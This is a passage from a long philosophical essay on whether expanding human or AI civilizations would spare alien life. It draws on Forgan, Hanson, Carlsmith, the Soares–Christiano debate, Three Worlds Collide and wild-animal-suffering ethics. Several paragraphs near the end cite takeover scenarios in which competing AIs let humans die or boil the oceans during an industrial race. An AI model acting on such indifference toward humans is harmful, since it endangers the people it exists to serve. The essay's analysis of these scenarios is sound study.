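where *c* is here the speed of light, *t* is the time between their beginnings and *d* is the distance between them. Forgan (2011), in *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony*, ran 30 simulations of a galaxy in which complex life is rare. In every one of them, the chain of influence broke at least once. Forgan (2016), in *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?*, went on to count the separate groups that would form. With 500 civilizations, a single club formed only if they lasted for more than about 250,000 years on average, and it was more likely if they all arose close together in time. Otherwise the galaxy contained several cliques, each with its own customs. Forgan concluded that if everyone did follow one rule, somebody had probably imposed it by political or military means.

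Human settlers would have an advantage over Forgan's civilizations, because they all come from one planet and could leave with the same rule. That answers most of Hart's objection about Procyon and Sirius but not the one about Vega, since settlers can change their minds after they leave. Forgan notes that a clique that once took its treaties seriously may drop them as its membership changes. But a spared planet is less fragile than a zoo, because a biosphere could survive any number of radio messages and most visits, while a single message from outside would end the zoo.

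Earth's history doesn't show that restraint can last. Life here has gone undisturbed for about four billion years, but we would expect that whether powerful neighbours had spared it or had never existed. Crawford and Schulze-Makuch (2024) ask whether the explanation for the apparent absence of extraterrestrial technological civilizations is "the zoo hypothesis or nothing", where "nothing" means that such civilizations have always been very rare or absent. Crawford (2026) leans towards rarity, because there seems to be no reason why many civilizations would all keep the same rules. If Crawford is right, no civilization has had to hold back for life on Earth to survive.

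### Guards

To stop a lone defector, guards would have to live near the planet they protect and be able to act without asking anyone. A report of trouble from the far side of the Galaxy would take tens of thousands of years to reach Earth, and a reply would take just as long. A report from the most distant galaxies that ships can reach might never arrive, because the expansion of space would carry it away.

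The guards would also have very little warning of a ship travelling near the speed of light. If a ship sets out from 100 light years away at 99% of the speed of light, the light from its launch reaches the guards after 100 years and the ship arrives one year later. At half the speed of light, they would have a century to prepare. The guards would therefore need to be ready all the time. Centauri Dreams' *Galactic ‘Nature Preserves’ over Deep Time* (2024) argues that the keepers of a galactic preserve would have to maintain their equipment over geological ages. It also argues that the inhabitants would notice their keepers. That would ruin a zoo meant to be secret, but it wouldn't harm a reserve that only has to keep ships out.

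Guards would be easy to build but hard to trust, because any guards strong enough to stop every ship would also be strong enough to take the planet. Adding them creates one more group that could defect.

The same distances make it hard to enforce a trade. Ord suggests that moral traders check each other's receipts, or put money in escrow and lose it if they break the deal. Neither works if the evidence takes a billion years to arrive. The original agreement would have to put the guards on board before the first ships left, and the majority would have to accept armed machines in territory that was otherwise its own. Forethought expects superintelligent AI to make "iron-clad contracts" possible. If it does, the 2% might have to win only one negotiation, before departure; otherwise they would have to rely on the goodwill of people they could never check on.

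### What people would want if they knew more

Some people would rather have an AI work out what humanity wants than leave the decision to votes or markets. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". As Carlsmith describes it, the AI would do what people alive today would want if they were idealized, to the extent that their idealized selves would agree.

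If 2% of the idealized people cared about aliens and 98% didn't, there would be no agreement to protect aliens, so the AI would not act on the minority's behalf. But the majority wouldn't automatically get its way either, because the 2% would object. Yudkowsky wrote that it should be easier to break an agreement than to create one, so a small group that felt very strongly might stop the AI from taking inhabited systems on everyone's behalf.

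The outcome would then depend, as it did with vetoes, on what happens when the AI does nothing. If people could still send their own ships, the majority would take the systems themselves, but if the AI ran all the ships, the aliens would be safe. The relevant percentages are also those after idealization, when today's 2% could become a large majority or nobody at all.

The AI extrapolates only human wishes. Yudkowsky wanted to include everyone, not only the AI's programmers, for reasons such as fairness and "not being a jerk". Carlsmith thinks the same reasons would cover AIs with different values if we already shared the world with them. Those reasons would seem to cover an alien civilization too, which would then no longer depend on a friendly 2%. But the AI would have to start before anyone had met the aliens, and alien microbes have no wishes to extrapolate.

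Carlsmith also points to the liberal tradition of forbidding killing and theft even if most voters would gain from them, rather than adding up people's preferences. Under voting, dividing and bargaining, humans share out the inhabited systems among themselves. But if a system already belongs to the beings who live there, the 2% don't have to trade for it.

Many of the 98% might support a law against robbing aliens, even though they would never pay to protect them. Carlsmith admits that an ethic against robbery leaves hard questions open, such as whether wild animals have a right to their territory.

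## Would people who care about aliens leave them alone?

The argument's fifth premise is that people who care about aliens want them left alone. This premise gets harder to defend the more people care, because they may want to make the aliens happier, wiser or better. A law against robbery would protect aliens from people who want their star, but it would do less to stop people who want to improve the aliens' lives or character.

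### The meaning of friendship

In the 2023 exchange with Christiano, Soares doubted that humans have the kind of concern the argument needs. He said he might spend $5 to give all fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could do it in a way that eventually made them wiser and taught them the meaning of friendship. He guessed that humans who met a young alien species would influence how it developed rather than grant its wishes or let it mature by itself. He thought that people do want to do right by the weak but also have strong ideas about how the weak ought to turn out.

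The objection turns the smallness of the sacrifice against the aliens. A kindness share measures how much people would give up, but not what they would do with it. Suppose an owner values leaving the aliens alone at *v* and improving them at *r*, and improving them takes *d* more resources. The owner will improve them if

*r* − *v* > *d*.

Sending teachers takes few extra resources once someone has given up a planet's sunlight, so *d* is close to zero. A slight preference for improving the aliens is then enough for that person to intervene, just as a slight preference for sparing them was supposed to be enough to save them. Soares saw this as the usual reason people don't devote even a millionth of their resources to something, because a similar option they like better takes the same amount. He also considered whether humans might copy the whole civilization, grant one copy its wishes and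 teach the other friendship, but he was sceptical.

Christiano replied that ordinary people don't help like this. If the creatures they are trying to help really dislike it, they try something else. He allowed that some utilitarians might, without reflecting, help in a way that the beneficiaries consider as bad as murder. But most people, he said, would ask first and have some notion of autonomy and self-determination. They wouldn't need to work out the aliens' extrapolated volition to avoid killing everyone.

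Soares answered that his aliens might never object. Their preferences aren't very consistent, so they agree to each step and end up with an outcome they would have rejected if they had thought it through at the start. He compared them to teenagers with foolish philosophies and the power to make permanent commitments.

Something like this has happened on Earth. In 1952 the anthropologist Lauriston Sharp described how missionaries gave steel axes to the Yir Yoront, an Aboriginal people in northern Australia. The older men had owned all the stone axes, and women and younger men had to borrow them. The missionaries gave steel axes to women and young men too, and everyone was glad to have one. But much of the society, including its trade and its ideas about authority, had depended on borrowing axes, and it began to break down.

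Asking first would not have prevented this. It also wasn't murder, and Christiano was arguing only about outcomes the aliens would consider as bad as death. Sparing the aliens also requires leaving them free to continue on their own course. Christiano could be right that kind people wouldn't destroy an alien society, and Soares could also be right that they wouldn't leave it alone.

Another participant asked whether the worst case would just be leaving the aliens alone. Anyone who feared that power or wisdom would ruin the aliens' lives could decline to give them any. The participant added that if you can care about what aliens want, you can also care about how they would reconsider it.

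People who care about aliens could always leave them alone, but that doesn't mean they would. One person in the same discussion would decide by the golden rule. If they would be grateful to aliens for showing them the value of "FizBralxx", they would probably teach aliens the value of friendship. By that rule, people who would welcome improvement themselves have no reason to leave aliens alone.

### Help that nobody asked for

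Human history gives Soares a good deal of support. From the 1880s to the 1990s, Canada's government and churches put about 150,000 Indigenous children into residential schools, which tried to replace their languages, religions and customs. Many parents objected, and some hid their children, but in 1920 the government gave itself the power to compel attendance. Thousands of children died in the schools. The government partly wanted to be rid of its obligations to Indigenous peoples, but many of the people who worked in the schools believed they were saving the children.

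These helpers didn't stop when the beneficiaries objected. They decided the parents were wrong about what was good for the children, and they had the power to act on that judgment. Canada's prime minister apologised for the system in 2008, more than a century after it began.

Officials in Brazil learned somewhat faster. Before 1987, they sought out isolated groups and tried to make friendly contact, often because they believed contact would protect these groups from people who would treat them worse. Epidemics followed, and some of the same officials then pushed for the present policy of staying away. People who care about others can therefore come to prefer leaving them alone, but these officials did so after seeing their help kill people they meant to protect.

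The missionary who died on North Sentinel Island in 2018 had also gone there to help. He broke the ban on visiting because he wanted to save the islanders' souls, while people with no interest in the islanders easily obeyed it.

### Respecting boundaries

Carlsmith describes a form of kindness that is less likely to end this way. A nice agent, in his sense, responds directly to what others want. If aliens don't want to die, that by itself is a reason not to kill them, although other reasons could outweigh it. He adds that we should help them on their own terms when this takes little effort, and treat them with respect.

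Much of this kind of ethics is about boundaries. People treat areas such as bodies, homes and countries as belonging to different agents, and follow rules about when others may enter them. Carlsmith uses the term "meddling preference" for a wish about what somebody else does inside their own area. He imagines a law-abiding human sect whose members spend their money on paperclips and stack the boxes in their garages. A liberal neighbour may find this a sad waste, but it is the sect's own business.

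Someone who wants to maximize good outcomes has no separate rule against crossing other people's boundaries. They count what happens in a neighbour's garage as part of the world's value, so if the neighbour makes paperclips there, they see each one as a chance to do better. Carlsmith thinks a theory of value could be based only on whether people respect boundaries, but that few are. Most include welfare, beauty or knowledge wherever they occur, which gives their followers a reason to rearrange an alien society even if its members are content.

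Carlsmith doesn't think boundaries are absolute. Parents may not torture their children in private, and some human rights abuses justify crossing a national border. He thinks that as computers become able to run minds that suffer, nobody should be free to abuse those minds in private either. In these cases, someone inside the boundary is usually already violating someone else's boundaries. An outsider may cross a boundary to stop a genocide, but not because the inhabitants are using matter wastefully.

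Carlsmith thinks that if a human woke up among peaceful aliens who used all their resources to make paperclips and felt no suffering and very little happiness, it would probably be right to leave them mostly alone. The human might move to another planet, but wouldn't convert the paperclip factories to something more fun.

Carlsmith leaves open when something becomes someone's property, and the answer could greatly change how much humans would have to give up to spare aliens. If a civilization owns only its planet, humans could take its sun without violating its property rights.

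Vladimir Nesov, another participant in these debates, proposed strict non-intervention as the first approximation of kindness. This rule is easier to follow than granting wishes, because nobody has to understand an alien mind to stay away from it. The owner could also put it into the ships' instructions before they left.

The strict rule is only a first approximation, though. Visitors who followed it would let nearly five million children under five die on Earth each year, most of them from causes that visitors with better medicine could prevent. They would also let an asteroid hit the planet when they could easily have pushed it aside. Most people would think that a kind visitor ought at least to deflect the asteroid, and probably to offer the medicine. But allowing visitors to make offers brings back the problem with the steel axes.

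Strict non-intervention is also harder to practise than it sounds. *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* (Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman, 2011) describes several ways visitors could hurt us by accident. They might bring an invasive species, or a disease that could do great harm by infecting crops even if it could not infect humans. They might crush us during an unrelated manoeuvre, as people destroy habitats without noticing what lives there. Even information could do damage, for example by demoralizing a society that learned how far behind it was.

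To follow the rule strictly, the newcomers would therefore have to stay out of the system and perhaps out of sight. The paper compares this to the "prime directive" in *Star Trek*, which forbids interference with less advanced cultures. But a civilization surrounded by neighbours it cannot see will eventually try to leave its home system, and the neighbours will have to respond.

### Aliens who eat their children

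In 2009 Yudkowsky published *Three Worlds Collide*, a novella written partly to illustrate points about metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true. In it, decent humans meet aliens they cannot bear to leave alone.

The first part, *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, introduces a crystalline species that the crew calls the Babyeaters. A parent may have a hundred children, but only one in a hundred can survive because there was never enough food, so the adults eat the rest. The children can think and talk, and they protest and scream as their parents eat them. The Babyeaters now have the technology to limit themselves to one birth each, but they refuse to use it. Their word for "good" means "to eat children", and although they love their children, they regard overcoming that love for the good of the tribe as the central act of a moral life.

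One officer wants to destroy the alien ship at once and send an army to rescue the children. Somebody asks what will happen when those children grow up and want to eat their own. The officer then suggests altering the species to have one child at a time, and the ship's psychologist replies that the altered aliens would loathe themselves. The crew can't accept either exterminating the Babyeaters or leaving them alone.

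Then a third species arrives, the Superhappies, who have abolished pain among themselves and see human suffering much as humans see the eating of children. They are more powerful than the other two species and scrupulously fair. They propose that the Babyeaters eat their young before they become conscious, and that humans give up physical pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles. In return, the Superhappies will take up humour and art that humans enjoy. To compensate the Babyeaters, humans and Superhappies will also bear extra infants and eat them before they can think.

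The human commander says humans chose to keep their pain. The Superhappies reply that human children never chose it, and that a child in pain just wants it to stop. The crew had used the same argument against the Babyeaters. In one ending, humanity accepts the bargain, and many people kill themselves before the change. In the other, the crew blows up a star to cut the Superhappies off from Earth, although billions of people live near it.

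The Superhappies are a problem for Christiano's reply because they do consult their beneficiaries. They listen to the objection, sincerely try to make up for it, and go ahead anyway. The Babyeaters are a problem because the beneficiaries disagree with each other. The adults want the humans to stay away, but the children want to be saved. According to one officer, the adults eat ten times their own number of children every year. A visitor who gave everyone's wishes equal weight would therefore side with the children.

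A story can't show how likely any of this is. Carlsmith points out that Yudkowsky had his humans meet a species that eats its own conscious, suffering children, rather than one that merely makes paperclips. Carlsmith thinks crossing a boundary could be right in such a case, because the adults are violating the children's boundaries. He also notes that the humans look for ways to save the children while preserving the species' culture.

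The Superhappies stretch the same exception much further. Human children suffer without having agreed to it, and a visitor who treated all such suffering as a violation could justify remaking nearly any society. An exception limited to torture and slaughter leaves most civilizations free, but extending it to pain as minor as a scraped knee leaves none. Humans would have to set the limit for aliens whose suffering they might badly misread.

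Some of the story's readers would have left the Babyeaters alone. In the comments on *The Super Happy People*, the third part, one opposes a war on them because the next species to disagree with us might be stronger than we are. "What sort of universe do we want to live in?" the reader asks. This reader also applies the golden rule, but as a reason for restraint, because they don't want anyone to remake humans. The reader expects such a war to end in extermination, and notes that countries don't usually invade each other over practices like female circumcision.

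Another commenter expected real humans to be extremely indignant about the Babyeaters and then do nothing. One of the story's characters likewise predicts that the shock will fade once people work out how much money and how many lives a rescue would take, and that everyone will wait for somebody else to go first.

That seems right about humans at war with a species nearly as strong as they are, but the argument about aliens concerns a civilization with billions of galaxies and a species with one planet. If sparing that species takes trivial effort, reforming it may too. People too lazy to interfere today might interfere once machines could do it for them.

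There are gentler ways to help. A reader of the same chapter suggested that aliens should be allowed to invite human infants to leave their parents and join them. Humans could likewise offer refuge to any Babyeater child who asked. Since only one child in a hundred survives, the other 99 could leave without reducing the adult population. The species would survive, but the practice at the centre of its morality would end.

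### A planet that wants to become paperclips

The discussion under Greenblatt's 2025 post included a case in which the aliens may all be willing. Greenblatt had asked whether humans who came across aliens that wanted to stay on their planet, and not have it turned into computers, would do anything to them that the aliens would consider as bad as being killed.

A commenter responded by imagining a planet of conscious paperclippers. They aren't single-goal machines, and their children would grow up to enjoy all sorts of things if raised differently. But conventional morality there holds that the best possible future is to build a superintelligent paperclip maximizer and let it turn everyone into paperclips, including the children. The inhabitants would strongly object to being stopped. They wouldn't accept a large gift of paperclips somewhere else as a substitute, any more than humans would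 agree to die in return for a utopia elsewhere. The commenter didn't know what humanity would decide, but expected a significant faction to demand violent intervention.

These aliens share only a hobby with Carlsmith's peaceful paperclip-makers. They plan to kill their children, who could have wanted something else. They also plan to build a machine that would have no reason to stop at the edge of their planet, so their neighbours could intervene in self-defence. Another commenter thought humans might well forbid such a species from building a superintelligence. The commenter also suspected that humans would copy aliens' minds into computers, even against the aliens' will, because it would free so much room for others.

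In this case, sparing the paperclippers could also mean either saving them or respecting their wishes. Visitors can't do both, because the species would choose to stop existing.

The problem may be rare. One reply pointed out that evolution is unlikely to produce a species so eager to die, and suggested that the nearest human examples were the Aztecs and Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge, who killed well over a million people in less than four years. No country invaded Cambodia out of kindness. Vietnam invaded in late 1978 largely because the Khmer Rouge had been attacking its territory, and most governments condemned the invasion. Humans have let worse things happen to other humans than most aliens are likely to do to each other, although stopping them would have meant fighting a war.

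### Animals that nobody can ask

In a comment on *Three Worlds Decide*, the fifth part of the novella, a reader asks why humans should care about crystalline beasts when we don't want to make lions eat vegetables, even though lions' prey is much more like us. A reader of the earlier chapter draws the opposite conclusion, that if the Superhappies want to end suffering, they should also modify cats, chimps and dolphins and reshape the whole ecology.

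The comparison with the Babyeaters is closer than it looks. Suppose a pair of animals has *N* young over a lifetime and the population stays the same size. On average, only two of the young live to replace their parents, so the share that dies first is

1 − 2/*N*.

For a pair with 100 young, this share is 98%. A cod can lay several million eggs, so for cod it is more than 99.9999%, which is higher than the share of young that die among the Babyeaters.

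The philosopher Oscar Horta argued in 2010 that suffering probably outweighs happiness in nature, because most animals starve or get eaten soon after coming into existence, before they have had time to enjoy anything. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, has warned that space settlers could multiply this misery by carrying wildlife to empty planets or simulating ecosystems on computers. Both are mainly concerned with Earth's animals and their descendants, but the reasoning would apply equally to alien life that already existed.

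The arithmetic doesn't show how much suffering there is. Most cod die as eggs or tiny larvae, and may feel nothing. In 1995 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng published a model in which evolution made suffering exceed enjoyment, but in 2019 he and Zach Groff found a mistake in it. In the corrected model, either can be larger. Humans would know even less about suffering on another planet, where they couldn't be sure which animals felt anything.

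Anyone who concluded that a living world contained more misery than happiness could try to redesign its animals. If that were too difficult, they might think it kinder to end the biosphere painlessly. Destroying it would also free the planet and its sunlight for other uses, so *d* would be negative in the earlier inequality. People who wanted the star for themselves would gladly help, so a little compassion could put such a world in more danger than none at all.

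Several philosophers have defended leaving wild animals alone. In *Animal Ethics in Context* (2010), Clare Palmer argues that we have duties to help animals mainly when we have harmed them or made them depend on us. Newcomers would have done neither to alien animals. In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka treat wild animals as something like sovereign nations, which outsiders may sometimes help but shouldn't run. Alien grazers couldn't consent to having their lives managed, which on Donaldson and Kymlicka's view is a reason for caution.

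In practice, most people today seem to favor leaving wild animals alone, at least until they see the animals starving. Rangers at Oostvaardersplassen, a fenced nature reserve near Amsterdam, let herds of cattle, horses and deer live with little human help. In the winter of 2017–18, more than 3,000 of about 5,200 animals died. Rangers shot most of those that died, to save them from starving. Protesters threw hay over the fences, and the provincial government decided to limit the size of the herds.

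The animals people fed were large mammals on the edge of a city, and nobody fed the reserve's fish. This kind of sympathy depends on recognising the victims, so it might never extend to aliens that looked like sponges. But it changed the reserve's policy within a year of one bad winter, and a policy of sparing aliens would have to last for billions of years.

### Counting everyone equally

Baum and colleagues consider the reverse case, in which humans are the weaker party. They distinguish selfish aliens, who intrinsically value only their own civilization's lives or happiness, from universalists, who value the same things equally wherever they occur. On Earth, people associate universalism with peace. Baum and colleagues attribute this to humans being so alike that conflict makes nearly all of them less happy. That reason for peace might not hold between very different species.

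Universalists who valued life could destroy us and use our resources to support a larger number of other lives. They wouldn't be biased against us, because they would do the same to their own people if that supported more lives. The paper's comic example is *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, in which aliens demolish Earth to make way for a hyperspace bypass.

Universalists who valued civilizations themselves would be safer for us. Other things being equal, they would want ours to survive. According to the paper, there is only a remote possibility that they would sacrifice us to make room for more civilizations, because humans are so well suited to their environment. But they might see how quickly we expand and how many species we have destroyed, and decide that we threaten everyone else. They would then have a reason to strike early, because a civilization gets harder to destroy as it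 spreads. A few humans already argue that there should be far fewer of us, or none, for the sake of ecosystems.

The paper gives no probabilities for these scenarios, so it shows only that impartial concern can lead to violence. But humans might one day be in the universalists' position, watching a young species burn its forests and build rockets. Humans would then have the same reasons to act, and their own history might make them more suspicious of the aliens.

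Christiano regarded utilitarians as an exception among humans, and he was probably right about their numbers. They could still have a disproportionate influence on what happens to aliens, because they might be willing to give up much more than other people. Suppose that, in the earlier population where 2% care, nine-tenths of those who care would give up 1% of what they own to have aliens left alone. The remaining tenth are universalists who would give up half of what they own to do the most good. The first group would give up 0.018% of all resources and the universalists 0.1%, so the universalists would provide about 85% of the total.

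The 2% would also be bidding against each other, some to leave living worlds alone and others to reform them.

### Microbes, animals and civilizations

Well-meant interference threatens microbes less than any other alien life. They can't consent to it, but they also have no wishes to override and, as far as anyone knows, no suffering to relieve. In *Cosmos* (1980), Carl Sagan wrote that if Mars has life, we should leave the planet to the Martians, even if they are only microbes. Some people might still want to intervene, though their aims are unusual. The planetary scientist Christopher McKay would warm Mars to help native microbes flourish, and someone worried about wild animal suffering might want to sterilize the planet before the microbes evolved into animals.

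Space agencies have already made small sacrifices to avoid disturbing microbes that may not exist. NASA steered the Galileo probe into Jupiter in 2003 and the Cassini probe into Saturn in 2017 so that neither would hit a moon where something might live. Both probes were nearly out of fuel, and NASA mainly wanted to protect later searches for life. Still, people who care about alien microbes have so far mostly wanted to keep away from them.

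If Earth is typical, most inhabited worlds have no animals. Life here is perhaps 4.2 billion years old, and animals only about 0.6 billion. A visitor arriving at a random moment in that history would have had a six in seven chance of finding no animals, and about one chance in 400,000 of finding farmers. The objection that altruism leads to interference therefore hardly applies to some 85% of the worlds humans might spare, though it does apply to nearly all the beings who could mind what happened to them, since those beings live on the remaining worlds.

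The assumption that people who care about aliens would leave them alone is much weaker for worlds with animals but no civilization. Most people would probably leave the animals alone, out of respect for nature or because they never thought about it. But the animals can't ask anyone to stay away, and the people most troubled by their suffering could gain from ending the biosphere, as could people who want their star. Such worlds would be fairly safe under a general rule against entering inhabited systems, but much less safe if owners decided case by case.

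Christiano's reply is strongest for alien civilizations, where the stakes are highest, because civilizations can object. Few people who cared about an alien society would kill its members over their protests, so it would probably survive. Its freedom would be less secure, because humans would be tempted to rescue its victims. Canada's residential schools for Indigenous children show how easily a powerful society can persuade itself that other people's children need rescuing.

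A rule of non-intervention would have to apply to missionaries and doctors as well as miners. A single shipload of them could permanently end a civilization's isolation, so whoever enforced the rule would have to turn the ship back even if everyone on board had come to help.

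## Would the concern last through competition and long reflection?

The argument's sixth premise is that concern for aliens lasts as long as their planet needs guarding, which could be billions of years. Throughout that time, the guards have to keep wanting to turn back every ship, even one full of doctors. The premise could fail if settlers who care about aliens lose ground to settlers who don't, until hardly anyone who cares is left, or if settlers change their minds after thinking about the question for a very long time.

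### Settlers who give up nothing

When the debate about AI kindness resumed in 2024, one participant argued that competition is especially likely to wear away very small concerns. Suppose many groups of settlers, or many AI systems, compete for the same stars, and only some of them give up a little for aliens. The others have slightly more to put into new ships, so they found slightly more colonies, and those colonies inherit their habits. After enough rounds they own nearly everything, even if nobody dislikes aliens.

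The Hear This Idea episode *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future* discusses whether the agricultural revolution was an outcome that no one deliberately chose. Many early farmers seem to have been shorter and sicklier than the foragers before them, but farmers spread because farming fed more people per acre.

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, worked out how such a contest would affect settlers in space. He assumed that settlers have or develop different goals, and that each colony pursues its own. He also assumed that nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star system, so whoever lands first keeps it. Finally, he assumed that technology has stopped improving and that the fastest settlers have had time to pull away from the rest.

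In the model, a ship lands in a system, builds up resources there for a while, and launches a wave of new ships, many of which hit dust or break down on the way. The number that arrive is

*G* = *R* / (*C* × *A*),

where *R* is what the colony has built up, *C* is what each ship uses, and *A* is the number of ships it must launch for one to survive the trip. If *G* is above one, the colony can afford to have fewer descendants and get ahead instead, by launching sooner or aiming farther away. Sooner or later some colony will do that, and its descendants will form the new front. This stops only when *G* equals one. By then, just one of all the ships a colony launches founds a new colony on average, and everything the system yielded has gone into moving the front forward.

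A colony at that front has no resources to spare for aliens. Hanson's essay *The Great Filter* describes the same pressure, under which colonists who travel too slowly, linger too long or choose not to replicate end up outnumbered.

Some aliens might survive anyway. Hanson compares the settlers to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the trunks mostly untouched. They take whatever supports fast growth and move on without settling every system. A living planet that nobody could put to quick use might be left over, and Hanson suggests that Earth could be one. But slower settlers with different tastes could follow. A second wave from the same origin, at 79% of the first wave's speed, would still cover about half the volume that the first did, since 0.79³ is about 0.49.

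### How much a millionth matters

Christiano thought that selection against tiny amounts of kindness was trivial. Compound growth shows when he would be right. Suppose two groups start out equal, and one of them gives up a share *c* of its growth in every generation to spare aliens. After *n* generations, its size relative to the other group is

(1 − *c*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*cn*).

If *c* is a millionth, the kind group takes about 690,000 generations to fall to half the size of its rival. For humans, that would be 17 million years.

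Settlers have a lot of time, so the result depends on how far they travel in each generation. The table shows the kind group's size relative to the other group's after the front has moved 10 billion light years.

| Length of each hop | Generations | *c* = a billionth | *c* = a millionth | *c* = a thousandth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 light years | 1 billion | 37% | Essentially none | Essentially none |
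| 10,000 light years | 1 million | 99.9% | 37% | Essentially none |
| 1 million light years | 10,000 | Over 99.99% | 99% | 0.0045% |
| 1 billion light years | 10 | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% | 99% |

A small handicap becomes serious once the number of generations approaches 1/*c*. *Space races*, a paper on settling the universe fast, contrasts Hanson's model, where short hops mean many generations, with long-range probes like those of Armstrong and Sandberg, which fly directly to distant galaxies and need only a few. Selection therefore has plenty of time to act on a handicap of a millionth if settlers hop from star to star, but not if they fly from galaxy to galaxy. *Space races* adds that the long-range scheme wasn't designed for speed, so competition among the settlers might push them towards a different one.

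The table probably overstates the strength of selection, because it assumes that both groups multiply forever. They would eventually run out of stars, and after that neither group would gain anything more from being slightly thriftier.

At the front of expansion, speed matters more than numbers, and the speed of light limits how much a group can gain by being less generous. If two ships travelled at about 99% of the speed of light and one had a millionth less energy, it would arrive about 180 years later after a journey of 10 billion light years, ignoring the expansion of space. It would lose a race to the same galaxy if everything else were equal, but that would rarely be the case over such a distance. A generous group that had launched two centuries earlier would still arrive first.

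The handicap is even smaller in one reply to Hanson, which describes a hypothetical race between Eudaimonians, who want to fill the universe with happy lives, and Locusts, who only want to spread. Both must send ships with enormous libraries of maps and engineering knowledge. The Eudaimonians' ships must also carry instructions for what to do after the race, which might take up a billionth of the storage and slow each ship by a trillionth. After 10 billion light years, they would be about four days behind. An instruction to avoid living planets could be just as short.

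Such an order would be unlikely to change by accident, because computers can compare copies and correct errors. If a ship keeps three copies of each bit, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong, the majority will be wrong about three times in 10¹⁸. Living things have much weaker protection against such errors, so comparisons with biological evolution may exaggerate how quickly new kinds of settlers would appear.

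Settlers could still remove the order on purpose. One participant in the 2024 debate thought this would take much less than evolution, because a group only has to decide that winning is all that matters. But if its members would give up a millionth of everything for aliens, they have no reason to delete that wish just to gain a billionth. They would be tempted only if keeping it might make them lose the whole race.

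### Kindness that can wait

Christiano suggested in 2013 that natural selection favours patience, because the people who care today about what happens in a thousand years will have the most influence then. *Are selection forces selecting for or against altruism?* quotes this and sets out the usual objection, which is that altruists fall behind because what they give to strangers helps everyone's descendants equally, including those of people who gave nothing.

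The objection holds against altruists who give during the contest, but not against those who wait until it ends. The Eudaimonians could race as hard as the Locusts, burning whole solar systems for a little extra speed, and start creating happy lives only after the last galaxies had been claimed. Hanson agreed that settlers with enough foresight and self-control could keep a large share of the universe this way. The reply was that programming self-control into a probe should be easier than finding a human who has it.

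A patient settler can put off creating new lives and every other generous act, but it must leave inhabited worlds alone from the moment it arrives. If it burns an inhabited system for fuel, it can't spare the aliens there later.

The handicap is then the fuel those worlds would have provided, which is the same *f* × *s* as before. If one system in a million has life, the handicap is at most a millionth. If one in ten has life and the settlers spare whole systems, it is a tenth. A group that gave up a tenth of its growth in each generation would be half the size of its rivals after about seven generations. Sparing only the planets would bring the handicap back to less than a millionth. Where life is common, competition is therefore a much greater threat to sparing whole systems than to sparing only planets.

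### Calling off the race

Burning solar systems to arrive slightly sooner is a waste for nearly everyone involved, so they have good reason to agree to stop. Hanson (2008) argues in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that what our descendants will be like depends on how strongly they coordinate their behaviour during a crucial era. In nature, animals coordinate within a tribe at most, and selection shapes their behaviour beyond that.

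An agreement would have to bind settlers before they left. In a mailing-list exchange in 1998, Hanson pointed out that settlers in his model already move at the fastest speed anyone can sustain. If some of them broke a treaty and got ahead, catching them would take resources that grew roughly exponentially with their lead. The enforcers would therefore have to be among the settlers at the front, bound by the same rules.

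Carlsmith's 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?* distinguishes races that everyone would like to stop from races against rivals who enjoy racing. An AI that wants paperclips would agree to a truce, because it can't turn a star into paperclips if it burns that star while racing. Carlsmith's locusts, like the ones in the reply to Hanson, want only to grow and consume. They would burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, and there is nothing to offer them in return for slowing down.

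Carlsmith sees no way to protect against locusts except to prevent their creation or growth. That could require someone with power over everyone else, whom Carlsmith compares to Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children so that they couldn't overthrow him. Such an authority could seize a spared planet, as could the guards around it.

Locusts may never exist, and Carlsmith admits that it is slightly unfair to pick the worst rival from all possible ones. A rival could have moral rules or weak creatures to look after, and then neither side would have an advantage. Defenders may also have the upper hand in space, which people tell Carlsmith with a confidence he finds striking. If so, locusts could keep only what they reached first.

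Selection also works differently when someone with foresight does the selecting. *The Selfish Machine*, a reply to the claim that natural selection will make AI systems selfish, compares AI development to domestication, in which breeders choose which animals reproduce and may choose docile ones. Whoever builds the ships can likewise choose which wishes to copy into them, unless the builders are competing so hard that they copy whatever wins.

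A moral rule can be ruinous in a conflict if it keeps people from defending themselves at all. In 1835 about 900 Māori landed on the Chatham Islands, whose inhabitants, the Moriori, had a law against killing. The Moriori held a council and decided to offer peace and a share of the islands. The invaders killed about 300 of them and enslaved most of the rest. A rule against taking inhabited systems would be less of a handicap, because settlers could still fight for the empty ones.

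### A race can raise the price

The handicaps above assume that sparing a world takes the same share of resources whether or not anyone is racing. Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* describes how a race could raise that share. If several AIs are competing to industrialize and can't agree to slow down, keeping humans alive could take a substantial fraction of any one AI's resources. An AI that cared slightly would then let humans die, even though it cared as much as before.

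Competition can make even a short delay dangerous. Without rivals, Ord's figures imply that a civilization loses about four of its 20 billion galaxies for each year it waits, so spending a month moving factories away from a living planet would lose it about one part in 60 billion. Suppose instead that two rivals of equal size are building up industry in the same system, and each doubles its machines every month. If one stops for a month to protect the planet, it will be half the size of the other from then on. If the larger one can take everything, the smaller one could lose all it has because of that delay.

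A participant in the 2024 debate suggested that AIs in an all-out race might use so much energy that the oceans boil. To save the humans, an AI would have to build huge shelters. If it was willing to give up only a millionth or a billionth of its resources, that might not be enough to build them. The participant was fairly optimistic that the AIs would reach an agreement before that happened.

An alien biosphere would be harder to save than a few billion humans, because nobody can move an ocean's worth of life into a shelter. Builders could direct their waste heat away from the planet if they weren't in a hurry, but they might not bother during a race. Their rivals might also attack the planet because its protectors cared about it. Setting aside a millionth of all resources for the planet might therefore be ample in peacetime but do no good during a war.

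So competition is most dangerous to aliens near the start, when rivals are close together and growing quickly. Settlers who have already divided up the galaxies have much less to gain from a month's head start.

### The gods our ancestors fed

A civilization that avoids these races will have a long time to think, and some people worry about that more. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, where much of the debate took place, told Christiano that he didn't expect a mind that started out with some kindness to keep it through long reflection.

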